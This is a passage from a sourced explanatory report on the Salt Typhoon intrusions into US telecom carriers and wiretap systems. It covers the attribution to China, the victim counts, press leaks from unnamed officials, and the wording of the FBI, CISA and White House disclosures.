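# The Salt Typhoon telecom intrusions and their partial public disclosure

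## What was broken into, and who could be told

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers whom the US government ties to China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency. The name also refers to the group's best-known operation, a series of intrusions into American telephone and internet companies that came to light in 2024. CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* reports that US officials counted nine such companies, including AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Lumen. The hackers copied call records in bulk and took the content of calls and texts from a much smaller group of people. They also got into the equipment that the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

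The FBI began investigating the intrusions in late spring 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive's report on a briefing by federal officials that December. The public learned of them months later from newspapers quoting anonymous officials. The government then issued short statements that named no companies, and the companies added little. Whether that was a reasonable way to inform people depends a good deal on what the hackers could reach and who could have used the news.

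### What a carrier holds

A carrier is a company that runs a telephone or internet network. Its core network joins the local lines and mobile masts to one another and to the rest of the world. Much of the core consists of routers, machines that read the destination of each packet of data and pass it on. Whoever controls a router can change where traffic goes or send a copy of it elsewhere. Other systems in the core log each call and store customers' details. A mobile network also has to track roughly where every phone is to deliver calls.

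One well-placed foothold can therefore give an intruder wide access. In a press call transcribed by the White House (2024), Anne Neuberger, then the deputy national security adviser for cyber, said that at one carrier the hackers took over a single administrator account with access to more than 100,000 routers. She believed that such access let them locate millions of people and record phone calls at will, though her estimate of what they actually did was far smaller.

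Call records, also called metadata, are the data about a call or message rather than its content. The Nightly's *'Large number' of Americans' metadata stolen by Chinese, senior official confirms* lists the typical contents: whom someone called, for how long and from where. A year of these records shows which clinic, journalist or lawyer a person calls, and whose number appears late at night. In a separate theft of AT&T data, thieves took the call logs of at least one FBI agent, and Fortune (2025) reported the bureau's concern that the stolen data could expose its secret sources. A number that an agent calls every other week is enough to start looking for a source, even without the content of the calls.

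The Salt Typhoon hackers seem to have used records roughly as an index. Neuberger told reporters that the hackers had located a large number of phones in the Washington and Virginia area, and that officials believed they wanted to work out who owned each phone and whether the owner was a government target worth following up. They could then collect that person's calls and texts. On this account, the bulk theft of records and the eavesdropping were two stages of one operation, and far more people had only their records stolen than were also eavesdropped on.

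### The wiretap systems

When a judge approves a wiretap, the investigating agency sends the order to the target's carrier, which enters the target's number in its lawful-intercept system. The system copies that person's calls or messages as they pass and delivers the copies to the agency. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires American carriers to build this capability into their networks. Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025) notes that many other countries have similar laws.

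For a foreign intelligence service, the list of wiretapped numbers may be more useful than any recording. Suppose a Chinese officer has three contacts in Washington and finds one of their numbers on the list. The officer now knows that American investigators suspect that contact, and can break off the relationship, warn the contact, or keep talking and feed the listeners false information. The absence of the other two numbers is weaker evidence that those contacts are not under suspicion, since investigators don't always use wiretaps. If China shared the list, it would also expose ordinary criminal investigations to the recipients.

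The hackers got in, but it is less certain how much of this they obtained. Defense One reports that they breached several carriers' lawful-intercept systems, which house the wiretap requests. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were more guarded in a joint statement on 13 November 2024 (FBI and CISA, 2024). They confirmed the copying of certain information subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. That could mean the target lists, material collected on the targets, or part of either. Press reports went further and described a nearly complete list of wiretapped numbers.

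CALEA, passed in 1994, required carriers to build wiretap access into their networks, but it was debatable whether it also required them to secure that access. In December 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates carriers, proposed a ruling that the law does require them to secure their networks against unlawful interception, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *Salt Typhoon Cyberattacks* explains.

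### Who the hackers are, and what China answers

The public case against China rests on named companies. On 17 January 2025 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, a cybersecurity firm in Sichuan. According to the department's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025), the firm was directly involved in the telecom intrusions, and the Ministry of State Security had kept strong ties with it and with other hacking companies. The Treasury also sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker, for a separate intrusion into its own network.

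In August 2025, agencies from thirteen countries co-signed *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a technical advisory from the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency. It names two more firms, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology, and describes all three as suppliers of cyber products and services to the ministry and to units of the People's Liberation Army. The contractors therefore appear to have had more than one customer, which fits awkwardly with the usual description of Salt Typhoon as a single ministry's hacking team.

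The advisory's signatories decline to adopt any security company's label, and they warn that the activity they describe only partly overlaps with what the industry calls Salt Typhoon (or RedMike, or GhostEmperor, among others). This may be why the reported start dates differ. The Treasury and Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, say the group has been active since at least 2019, while the advisory traces its cluster of activity back to at least 2021. Victim counts have the same problem, since two officials may use "Salt Typhoon" for different sets of break-ins.

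China's government denies responsibility (Tucker, *Chinese hacking campaign hit a 9th U.S. telecom firm, White House says*, Associated Press). Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, told the Wall Street Journal that the US had produced no "conclusive and reliable evidence" of a link to the Chinese government (quoted in Newswav, *Chinese cyberattacks keep hitting the US*). Chinese officials have also reportedly accused American firms of fabricating evidence to frame China (Nusca, 2025, *‘Salt Typhoon’ Chinese hacking campaign spreads to hundreds of firms*).

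Any government would deny this, guilty or not, so the denial carries little weight. But Liu has a point about the public evidence. The Treasury's announcement asserts the firm's involvement without laying out proof, and the advisory describes the hackers' techniques in detail but covers the corporate connection in a few sentences. Outside readers have to take the link largely on the word of the signatories. Thirteen countries signed, including several with little to gain from a quarrel with Beijing, which lends the claim some weight, though some of them may have relied on the same American intelligence.

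### How much harm

The firmest count of breached carriers is nine. *White House says at least 8 U.S. telecom firms* (Madhani, 2024) reports that the White House said on 4 December 2024 that the intrusions had affected at least eight, along with dozens of countries. Neuberger added a ninth on 27 December.

The usual figure for call records is "more than a million", but sources differ on whether it counts people or records. In December, ABC News reported, in 6abc's *Chinese espionage campaign scooped up data*, that the hackers had likely stolen information about more than a million customers. That month an industry source also gave NBC News a similar number of people, in a passage quoted by Techdirt's *AT&T, Verizon Fail To Inform Customers About Major Salt Typhoon Hack*. Nusca, relaying the FBI's account the following August, gives more than a million call *records*, which could come from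 far fewer people. Someone who makes ten calls a day generates 3,650 records a year, so fewer than 300 such people would account for a million. The December reports are probably right that the figure counts people, but both rely on unnamed sources.

For calls and texts, Neuberger estimated in December 2024 that "probably less than 100" individuals were affected. By August 2025, the FBI put the number at more than 100 Americans, including Donald Trump. The FBI's figure counts people whose calls and texts the hackers targeted, which may not be quite the same as the people whose communications they obtained.

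The widest counts also date from August 2025, and writers often confuse them. TechRepublic's *Salt Typhoon Cyber Spies Breached 80+ Nations, FBI Warns* (2025) correctly lists them separately, as more than 200 organisations in the United States and victims in over 80 countries. Defense One reports that the FBI notified at least 600 organisations because the hackers had shown interest in their systems. That figure is not a count of breaches, since the hackers may not have broken into all of them.

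All of these numbers are based on incomplete records, and no later investigation can fully correct them. Neuberger said the hackers erased logs and that in many cases the companies had not kept adequate ones. She expected that some details of the intrusions' scope would never be known.

### Five audiences

In a breach like this, at least five groups have a claim to be told: the government, other possible victims, the people whose data the hackers took, investors, and the general public. They need different information and hear it from different people, so disclosure involves more than one event.

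In most breaches the victim company tells the government, but here much of the notification went from the government to the companies. According to the first joint statement from the FBI and CISA, in October 2024, the FBI identified the malicious activity and the two agencies then notified the affected companies. Information also had to pass between parts of the government. The Senate received a classified briefing on 4 December, about six months after the FBI opened its inquiry.

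Other possible victims need technical detail early, while the intruder may still be inside their networks. American officials sent key carriers a "hunting guide" that described the hackers' techniques, which led to the discovery of the ninth affected carrier. On 3 December, CISA (2024) and partner agencies published a companion guide to hardening networks. A much fuller public document did not appear until August 2025. Marc Rogers, a telecom security specialist, welcomed it in Defense One as help for networks that had been struggling to evict the hackers "for a year or more", which also implied that it came late.

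The FBI notified people whose calls or texts the hackers had intercepted. It had no plans to alert the million or so people who had only records stolen, according to the NBC report, and the carriers had not contacted most of them either. PhoneArena's *AT&T and Verizon are withholding crucial information from over a million customers* quotes an FBI official who said that telling customers about stolen records was the carriers' job.

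A separate US securities regulation, Item 1.05, covers investors. It requires a listed company to report a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company makes that judgement itself, and the Attorney General can postpone the report on grounds of national security or public safety. No comparable rule covers the general public, which learns only what the other parties disclose.

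A hypothetical customer in Arlington, Virginia, works for a federal department. The hackers copied her call records in 2024 but never listened to her calls. The FBI was investigating by late spring, and by late October it had notified the affected carriers, including hers. From late September she could have read in a newspaper that Chinese hackers were inside American networks, but not that she was affected. Some weeks later, a rival carrier might have used the hunting guide to search its own routers. In December the FBI had no plan to contact her, and her carrier had probably not done so. If she owned shares in that carrier, she might have learned something from an investor filing that nobody had told her as a customer.

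The public was still learning details two years later. In August 2026, DiMolfetta's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026) reported the results of a House inquiry into Chinese state-owned carriers, one of whose networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers. An account published later that month, summarised in SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), described how T-Mobile staff had removed the hackers in 2024 by cutting a cable in a data centre. In November, a lawsuit made public a warning about weak telecom networks that CISA had commissioned and had withheld since 2022.

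| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late September to early October 2024 | Newspapers report Salt Typhoon intrusions at US internet providers, then access to wiretap systems | Press reports |
| Late October 2024 | First joint statement by the FBI and CISA | CISA |
| 13 November 2024 | Second joint statement confirms theft of call records, private communications and court-order data | CISA |
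| 3–4 December 2024 | Hardening guidance published; White House counts at least eight US carriers | CISA; Madhani |
| 27 December 2024 | White House counts nine US carriers | White House |
| 17 January 2025 | Sanctions on Sichuan Juxinhe | U.S. Treasury |
| July 2025 | Release of a Homeland Security memo on the breach of a state's National Guard | Defense One |
| 27 August 2025 | Joint advisory by agencies of thirteen countries; FBI gives figures of some 80 countries and 600 notified organisations | NSA; Defense One |
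| August 2026 | House findings on Chinese state carriers; account of T-Mobile's cable cutting | DiMolfetta; SC Media |
| 19 November 2026 | Press reports on the withheld 2022 telecom security report, disclosed in a lawsuit | CNA |

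## What the press reported from unnamed officials

For a month in the autumn of 2024, Americans learned about Salt Typhoon only from news reports, which relied mostly on unnamed sources. Officials confirmed some of the sources' claims within days and others months later, but they still haven't confirmed the rest. Later chronologies repeat a few mistakes from those weeks.

### From internet providers to wiretaps

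The Wall Street Journal first reported the intrusions on Wednesday 25 September. It said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into "a handful" of American internet providers in recent months, in a campaign that investigators called Salt Typhoon. It credited "people familiar with the matter", a phrase that can cover an FBI agent, a company lawyer or a consultant. The article named no provider, and it said more about what the hackers might do (take stored data, or launch a damaging attack) than about what they had done. A subscriber to the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network operators, soon posted the article's opening paragraphs there and wondered why the hackers would stop at American companies. Eleven months later the FBI counted victims in more than 80 countries.

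The second story, on 5 October, was far more specific. Again citing people familiar with the matter, Krouse, Volz and colleagues (2024) reported in the Journal's *U.S. Wiretap Systems Targeted in China-Linked Hack* that the hackers had breached AT&T and Verizon, among others. They also reported that the hackers might have had access for months or longer to the equipment carriers use to answer court-approved wiretap requests. The security writer Paganini (2024) relayed the Journal's explanation that the hack had been kept quiet because disclosure could have harmed national security.

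The Washington Post followed on 6 October with a longer account, which Stars and Stripes (2024) reprinted. It described its sources in more detail: US officials who wanted anonymity because the matter was sensitive, a US security official, a former senior intelligence official, and two people who knew about Verizon's response. The officials named Verizon, AT&T and Lumen and thought other companies were probably affected too. Among themselves they blamed an arm of China's Ministry of State Security, but they cautioned that the government had made no official attribution.

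The officials were also cautious about the wiretap systems. The security official saw "some indication" that the hackers had gone after them, but nobody yet knew whether the hackers had obtained lists of surveillance targets, the targets' communications, or neither. The officials were more definite about Verizon. A current and a former official said the hackers had apparently copied some data from the company by reconfiguring Cisco routers without anyone noticing.

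### Politicians' phones

On 25 October the New York Times reported that the hackers had targeted phones used by Donald Trump, then the Republican candidate for president, and his running mate, JD Vance. According to a reprint of the story, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Chinese hackers target phones of Trump, Vance in cyberattack* (2024), investigators had found the intruders earlier in the year but had only recently worked out that they were pursuing particular phone numbers. This helps explain why the story came out a month after the first reports. The Trump campaign had learned of the targeting that week. The Times's sources did not know what data the hackers had taken, if any, or whether they could read text messages.

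The FBI and CISA published their first joint statement the same day. It confirmed that hackers affiliated with China had broken into commercial telecom networks but did not name the carriers or the targets. Three people then confirmed the Times's story to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *AP sources*, and one of them said the hackers had also targeted people associated with Kamala Harris's campaign.

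Later reports described theft as well as targeting. On 2 November, Cadell reported in the Post article *China's Typhoon hacks ahead of U.S. election spurred by elite competition* that the hackers had collected audio of calls by American politicians and their staff. She cited researchers as well as people familiar with the attack, so at least some of the information came from outside government.

Three days later, on election day, the Journal reported that the hackers had chosen several dozen targets and might also have collected the data of thousands of people who had been in touch with those targets. Engadget's *New report details 'vast spying' by China-linked telecom hackers* (2024) summarised the Journal's other main claim, that the hackers could have reached the phone data of almost any customer of a breached carrier. On 8 November, ABC News's *Chinese hacking effort is far more pervasive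 than previously reported, sources say* (Thomas, Barr and Date, 2024) reported that the hackers had got into the phone of one of Trump's lawyers.

The second joint statement, on 13 November, confirmed the outline of these reports, but the agencies gave no figures and again named nobody.

### More carriers

Two days after that statement, the Journal added T-Mobile to the list. IEEE ComSoc's *WSJ*, a close summary of the story on an engineering society's blog, quotes the company as saying that the attack had not affected its systems "in any significant way" and reports that it had no evidence of harm to customer information. Culafi, in *Risk & Repeat*, wrote that month that T-Mobile had confirmed the compromise, which is more than the company conceded to the Journal. The Journal story also contained a weaker claim, that investigators suspected the hackers of using artificial intelligence or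 machine learning. That claim rested on an unnamed person's account of the investigators' suspicions, and neither joint statement mentions it.

The Post's next large story, on 21 November, had a named source. Mark Warner, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the intrusions the worst telecom hack in the country's history. According to a summary in World Politics Review's *China Breaches U.S. Telecom Networks*, more than a dozen systems were breached, including those of the three largest carriers. In December, the White House counted nine companies. The figures may be compatible, since one company can run several systems, but no official has endorsed the higher one.

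A day after the Post's story, The New York Times (2024) reported that officials were increasingly alarmed and that the hackers had been inside the networks for more than a year before Microsoft researchers detected them. On 5 November, the Journal had estimated eight months or more. By January, the Journal was reporting that the hackers had spent about six months in one carrier's wiretap systems and about 18 months in another's. The estimates grew as investigators found older traces, so each is best read as a minimum.

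The story published on 4 January 2025, which the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted, drew on interviews with about 50 officials in national security, law enforcement and business. It named three more carriers: Charter Communications, Consolidated Communications and Windstream. It stated as fact that the hackers had taken from Verizon and AT&T a list of people under court-ordered surveillance, including suspected Chinese agents. It also reported that investigators could not tell whether the hackers had managed to send live calls or texts from the wiretap systems back to China.

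On 27 December, Neuberger said hackers had used one account at a carrier to reach more than 100,000 routers, but she did not name the carrier. Eight days later, a person familiar with the matter told the Journal that it was AT&T, which declined to comment.

### How long confirmation took

The table counts days from the first report to the first official confirmation.

| Claim | First report | First official confirmation | Gap |
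|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China are inside US telecom networks | Journal, 25 September 2024 | First joint statement, 25 October | 30 days |
| AT&T, Verizon and Lumen are among the victims | Journal, 5 October | Neither joint statement named them; AT&T and Verizon acknowledged the attacks in late December | About 12 weeks, and from the companies |
| The hackers reached wiretap systems | Journal, 5 October | Second joint statement, 13 November | 39 days |
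| The Ministry of State Security is involved | Post, 6 October | Treasury sanctions, 17 January 2025 | 103 days |
| The hackers targeted Trump and Vance | Times, 25 October | FBI account of August 2025, which includes Trump | About 10 months |
| The hackers collected politicians' calls | Post, by 2 November | Second joint statement, which refers only to "private communications" | At least 11 days |
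| Data on thousands of the targets' contacts is at risk | Journal, 5 November | Second joint statement confirms theft of call records, without a number | 8 days |
| T-Mobile is a victim | Journal, 15 November | Neither joint statement named it | None |
| Hackers breached more than a dozen systems | Post, 21 November | None; the White House counted nine companies | None |
| Charter, Consolidated and Windstream are victims | Journal, 4 January 2025 | None | None |

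Two of the dates could be off by a day. Some references date the Journal's first story to 26 September, which would make the first gap 29 days, but *China-linked hackers target US internet providers* (Mendoza, 2024) dates it to Wednesday, 25 September. The Journal's wiretap story is marked as updated at 12:12 am on 5 October, so a first version may have appeared late the previous evening.

Officials usually took no more than six weeks to confirm what kind of activity had occurred. They took much longer to confirm the victims, and in these months they never confirmed most of the carriers. *Chinese hack of US telecoms compromised more firms than previously known*, a Reuters report published by KSL, describes AT&T and Verizon's acknowledgement as their first. It came nearly three months after the Journal named the two companies.

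The table also understates how long the public waited. To Vima reported that the FBI had been investigating since late spring and that US officials told some of the carriers during the summer. Customers of those carriers therefore went several months without any public report, and then another month without an official one.

The reports don't establish whether press coverage pushed the government to disclose the intrusions. The first joint statement came out on the same day as the Times's story about Trump, and the second came eight days after the Journal's longer account. But investigators were also notifying the campaigns in the week of the first statement, and officials who had begun telling politicians may have planned to tell the public anyway.

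### The August story and Volt Typhoon

Many chronologies of the telecom hack begin with a Washington Post report of 27 August 2024, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Chinese government-backed hackers penetrated U.S. internet providers to spy on users* (2024). It reported that Chinese government hackers had got into at least two major US internet providers and several smaller ones. The intrusions sound like Salt Typhoon's, but the only group the story names is Volt Typhoon.

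Salt Typhoon spies on communications, whereas US officials describe Volt Typhoon as People's Liberation Army hackers who gain hidden access to power, water and transport systems so that they can disrupt them in a war. In October the Post's sources said that the campaigns were separate and that they had seen no evidence of coordination.

The main technical detail in the August story was a flaw in Versa Director, a program that internet and IT providers use to manage their customers' networks from one place. Researchers at Lumen found that hackers had exploited it as early as 12 June 2024, before Versa had a fix. The researchers saw hijacked home and small-office routers briefly contact a port that only a paired Versa server should use, followed by hours of large encrypted connections. The hackers then planted a program that captured users' passwords, which would let them enter the customers'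 networks as legitimate users. Lumen counted four victims in the United States and one abroad, and attributed the exploitation to Volt Typhoon with moderate confidence.

The attribution has held up since. MITRE ATT&CK's *Versa Director Zero Day Exploitation*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, lists the campaign under Volt Typhoon. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* reported that Lumen's researchers had again tied the flaw to the group, this time through a network of hijacked devices that the group uses to hide its location. The attribution is still largely Lumen's own, and repeating it doesn't make it independent. But it is strong enough to justify leaving the Versa flaw out of an account of Salt Typhoon, or at least to require anyone who includes it to explain why.

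The rest of the August story is harder to tie to a particular campaign. Lumen told the Post that it had found three hacked American internet providers, only one of them large. People familiar with what the story calls "separate campaigns" spoke of at least two major providers. If "large" and "major" mean roughly the same thing, at least one of those major providers was not among Lumen's three. That breach may have been an early sign of Salt Typhoon. It could also have been something else, since the story describes another case, found by the security firm Volexity, in which a different Chinese group altered the web addresses that a provider's customers were trying to reach.

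Early coverage left it unclear whether the Post's August report was about Salt Typhoon. In September, Security Boulevard's *China-Backed Salt Typhoon Targets U.S. Internet Providers* (2024) described the Journal's first Salt Typhoon report as echoing the Post's. The Post's October article, in Stars and Stripes, mentioned the August report just after a passage on Volt Typhoon, without making clear which campaign it concerned. But the Journal had presented Salt Typhoon as previously undisclosed, and the Post credited the Journal with the first report of the October breaches. The Post would probably have claimed to be first if it had good grounds to do so. The safest starting date for public knowledge of Salt Typhoon is therefore 25 September.

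Some smaller errors involved the official record. In January 2025 TechRadar's *Salt Typhoon attacks may have hit more US firms than previously thought* dated the first publicity to the joint statement of 25 October, although the press had already been reporting on the intrusions for a month. Seldin (2024), in *Suspected Chinese hack of US telecoms reveals broader plot*, wrote that the breach was "first detected" that October, although the FBI had been investigating for months. Fortune (2024) reported in December that federal authorities had confirmed the targeting of Trump and Vance in October, but the Associated Press's report at the time shows that the FBI did not identify any target.

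Outlets also dropped hedges when they repeated each other's stories. Krouse and her colleagues wrote that the hackers had "potentially" accessed information from wiretap systems. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *WSJ* (2024), a Reuters summary published within a day or so, said the hackers had "obtained information" from those systems. The stronger claim turned out to be close to the truth, but nobody had published evidence for it by 5 October.

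### Who had reason to talk

Reporters rarely described their sources in enough detail to show who started the leaks, and guessing their identities from motives is unreliable. But some details in the stories narrow down who the sources could have been.

Investigators and security officials are the most likely sources for much of it, since the reports often describe what investigators thought. They may also have wanted to put pressure on the carriers. To Vima reports that relations between the government and the carriers grew tense, with each side accusing the other of falling short. The October details about Verizon's routers could have come from an official who thought the company was moving too slowly, or from someone who thought customers ought to know.

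Investigators also had a reason to keep quiet, because watching an intruder who doesn't know he has been seen can yield useful information, as the Times noted in October. They told the Journal that after its first reports, the hackers changed their behaviour and became harder to find and evict. This is the most direct evidence that publication did harm, but lawmakers were criticising these investigators for the slow eviction, so they had an interest in blaming the leak. Still, the Journal had no obvious reason to print a claim against its own work unless it thought the claim credible. The harm was also limited, because the hackers were still inside both companies' wiretap systems in October, weeks after the first story.

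Some of the information favoured particular companies. The Journal's T-Mobile story, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the hackers had taken no customer data from Lumen and had not reached its wiretap capabilities. Lumen stood to benefit from that report and later made a similar claim about customer data publicly. But a government official could have told the Journal the same thing, and the claim could be accurate whoever made it. At Verizon, staff from the FBI, Microsoft and Google's security division Mandiant were working in one room in Ashburn, Virginia. The person who described that room to the Post could have come from any of at least four organisations.

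Members of Congress and their staff are more plausible sources for the later stories than for the first. The Journal's January account mentions lawmakers who had received classified briefings "in recent weeks" and came away shocked. Nothing in the September story points to Congress, although some members may have known by then. Trump's campaign is a possible source for the Times's story about him, because the reporters knew what investigators had told campaign officials. The campaign could also use the story against its opponents. Its spokesman, Steven Cheung, blamed the White House and Harris for the hacking, though he did not confirm that the phones had been targets.

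There is almost no evidence that these leaks came from rivalry between agencies, a common explanation for leaks in Washington. The FBI, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security were all involved in the investigation, and their spokespeople declined to comment in October. No report describes one of them criticising another.

### What unnamed sources can establish

Reporting based on unnamed officials was good evidence that the intrusions had happened and of what investigators believed at the time. By mid-November the government had confirmed the break-ins and the main kinds of theft, all of which newspapers had already reported in some form. The main stories were right about the kind of damage and appeared weeks before the official account.

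The agencies' statement on 13 November adds less support to the Journal's 5 November report than it appears to, because the Journal's sources and the agencies were probably drawing on the same investigation. If the FBI had misread a log, both would have repeated the mistake. The statement did show that the agencies were willing to defend the finding in public, whereas an anonymous source risks little by being wrong. Separate evidence would have had to come from a source such as a carrier's own records or an outside researcher's data.

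Agreement between news outlets has the same weakness. Three people confirmed the Times's report on Trump to the Associated Press, but one or more of them may already have spoken to the Times. Readers cannot check for overlap when neither outlet identifies its sources. The second report does show that other reporters found the claim credible enough to print.

The figures were the least reliable part of these reports. Sources spoke of "several dozen" targets, "potentially thousands" of contacts and "more than a dozen" systems while investigators were still finding new information, and reporters seldom explained what the sources were counting. Officials were vaguer in public. In the week that ABC News's sources gave a figure of more than a million customers, officials at a briefing said only that the hackers had taken a "large amount" of data, according to ABC News' *Chinese espionage campaign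 scooped up data on thousands of US mobile phone*.

Unnamed sources also decide what to leave out, and readers cannot see what is missing. By 4 January 2025 the Journal had named seven carriers, while the White House had counted nine. If all seven belong to that count, two victims were still anonymous. Either no source gave the Journal their names, the reporters could not confirm them, or the paper withheld them. Customers of those two companies could not learn from the Journal's reporting that their carrier had been breached.

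## What the FBI, CISA and the White House said, and whom they told

Customers of those two carriers could not find out from the government either. Between October 2024 and August 2025, federal officials issued two joint statements, a hardening guide, a sanctions notice and an appeal for tips, but named no breached carrier in any of them. They also withheld the names when they briefed reporters in December.

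The written texts also gave much less detail than the briefings. Nearly every number the government released in those months came from officials speaking to reporters, some on condition of anonymity.

### Two statements, nineteen days apart

Before the agencies said anything, the House Homeland Security Committee (2024) wrote to CISA and the FBI on 18 October 2024 that it was "extremely concerned" about what the intrusion implied for American cyber defences. The committee cited the Journal's wiretap story and urged CISA to contact the operators of critical infrastructure more directly.

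A week later, CISA and the FBI published a statement of four sentences and about 110 words. In the first sentence, they confirmed that the government was investigating "unauthorized access" to commercial telecommunications infrastructure by actors affiliated with China. These terms are broad. Access doesn't imply theft, and infrastructure could mean a router, a customer database or a wiretap system. "Affiliated" could describe a serving intelligence officer or a hired contractor.

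The agencies also say that the FBI identified the malicious activity and that they then "immediately" notified the affected companies. They give no dates, so nobody outside the investigation can check how quickly this happened. The Washington Post's story of 21 November, reprinted as Anchorage Daily News' *Top senator calls Salt Typhoon ‘the worst telecom hack’* (2024), reports that industry alerted the government, which began to grasp how serious the hack was only in late September. Both accounts could be accurate if a company raised the alarm and the FBI then traced the activity on particular networks. But the FBI says it had been investigating since late spring, so either it took about four months to recognise the scale of the problem, or the Post was describing when more senior officials did.

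The remaining sentences invite other victims to come forward and promise cooperation with industry.

By 13 November the agencies were ready to describe the damage in a second statement, which CISA distributed by email. It is only about 50 words longer than the first. Most of the new information is in one long sentence, which covers three kinds of harm.

The agencies first say that the hackers compromised networks at "multiple telecommunications companies" to enable the theft of customers' call records. They give no figure for the theft and do not suggest that it was small.

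The agencies next reported the compromise of private communications belonging to "a limited number of individuals who are primarily involved in government or political activity". "A limited number" sets no upper bound, and "primarily" allows for victims outside politics, such as relatives or journalists. "Compromise" could mean that the hackers listened to calls as they happened, copied texts, or were merely able to do either.

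The agencies also confirmed that the hackers copied "certain information" that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. A week later, unnamed officials told the Post that the hackers had reached the system that logs wiretap requests, but that there was no evidence so far that they had compromised the system investigators use to listen. If that was right, the copied information was more likely to be lists of targets than recordings.

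| Point | 25 October 2024 | 13 November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it | Actors "affiliated with" China | "PRC-affiliated actors" (PRC stands for People's Republic of China) |
| What they entered | "Commercial telecommunications infrastructure" | Networks at "multiple telecommunications companies" |
| Call records | No mention | Theft, with no number and no limiting word |
| Calls and texts | No mention | "Compromise", for "a limited number of individuals" |
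| Wiretap data | No mention | Copying of "certain information" |
| Carriers' names, number of victims, dates, method | None | None |
| Whether the hackers still had access | No answer, though the agencies speak of mitigating the threat | No answer |

The November statement's limit on the number of people affected applies only to calls and texts, but some readers took it to cover the whole breach. MeriTalk, a trade publication about government technology, opened its report by saying that the hacks had affected "a limited number of individuals". It also wrongly reported that in October the agencies had identified Trump, Vance and Harris's associates as targets. WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities, reposted CISA's October text and added the names Verizon, AT&T and Lumen directly below. Readers of either page could easily have believed that the government had confirmed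 more than it had.

CISA's wording made the misreading more likely. Its 3 December notice announcing the hardening guide (CISA, 2024) repeats that the compromise of private communications affected a limited number of people, but does not mention call records. That same day, officials told reporters that the hackers had stolen a large number of records.

The wording changed again on 24 April 2025, when the FBI (2025) described the theft of "a limited number of private communications involving identified victims". Here "limited" applies to the communications rather than the people, and "identified" leaves open the possibility of victims the bureau hadn't found. The FBI was also firmer about call records, saying that the hackers' activity "resulted in" their theft, whereas the November text describes them breaking in "to enable" it.

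### Three briefings in December

Jeff Greene, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, and a senior FBI official who asked not to be named briefed reporters on 3 December, the day the guide came out. NBC Miami's *US officials urge Americans to use encrypted apps amid unprecedented cyberattack* reports that the FBI official divided the stolen material into call records, live calls of specific targets, and data in the systems that carriers use for court-ordered surveillance. He said the hackers had concentrated on records from the Washington area. ABC News treated the briefing as the first official acknowledgement that China could tell whom thousands of phone users were calling. The agencies had confirmed the theft in November without indicating its scale.

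The officials also would not name the carriers, estimate how many people the hackers had affected, or say how many people the FBI had alerted. The FBI official would not say whether the hackers had reached classified material. Carriers' wiretap systems can contain such material because some of the orders in them come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents in secret.

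A day later, Neuberger told reporters that officials did not believe the hackers had compromised any classified communications. Her answer could be true even if the hackers had copied classified orders naming suspected spies, because an order is a document rather than a communication. Nobody has shown publicly that they did, and officials have not clearly ruled it out.

Officials gave slightly different accounts of the hackers' motive on consecutive days. In the Tuesday briefing, they said the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information, according to Fortune (2024), and the FBI official described a conventional, if very large, spying operation. On Wednesday, a senior administration official told reporters that the purpose was espionage "but potentially for disruption at a time of crisis or conflict as well", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Spying and disruption call for different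 responses from carriers, and no official publicly explained the difference between the two accounts.

On Wednesday's call, Neuberger also gave the first official count of breached carriers, saying there were at least eight and that none had "fully removed the Chinese actors". This was more than the agencies had said in either joint statement. Axios' *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says* (2024) notes that the count came more than three months after the first news reports, but it appears to count from the Post's August story, which was probably about other intrusions. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the eight were telecom providers "or telecom infrastructure companies", so some may not sell phone service to the public. The senior official said the hacking had begun at least a year or two earlier. Madhani quotes the same official as estimating that a "low,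 couple dozen" countries were affected. According to CyberScoop's *White House*, the officials did not name the countries or give a full list of the companies.

The White House's count of eight companies was well below the press figures. The Post reported more than a dozen telecommunications companies. World Politics Review's summary calls them systems, which would be easier to reconcile with eight companies, but the reprinted article refers to companies. Politico reported that the hack had probably affected up to 80 telecom and internet providers, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). The White House may have counted only breaches it could prove, while the newspapers' sources included suspected ones, but this is a guess because officials never explained how they counted.

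At the 27 December briefing, a reporter asked Neuberger when investigators had discovered the ninth carrier. She explained how the company was found but didn't give a date, according to the White House transcript. Another reporter asked whether any carrier had fully evicted the hackers. She replied that networks were not defensible enough, and that officials would feel more confident about eviction once the Federal Communications Commission had imposed minimum security rules.

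The commissioners had until 15 January to vote on those rules, and Neuberger spent much of the briefing arguing for them. She quoted British officials who believed that their own telecom regulations would have helped them find and contain such an attack sooner. The details she released about the carriers, including the administrator account with access to 100,000 routers and the inadequate logs, supported her case. They may well be accurate, and a White House seeking new regulation had good reason to publish them, but less reason to publish names. The Record's *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets* notes that the White House did not identify the ninth company, and *A massive Chinese campaign just gave Beijing unprecedented access to private texts* (Tucker, 2024) reported that the FBI had still not publicly identified anyone whose communications the hackers had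 accessed.

### The advice to use encryption

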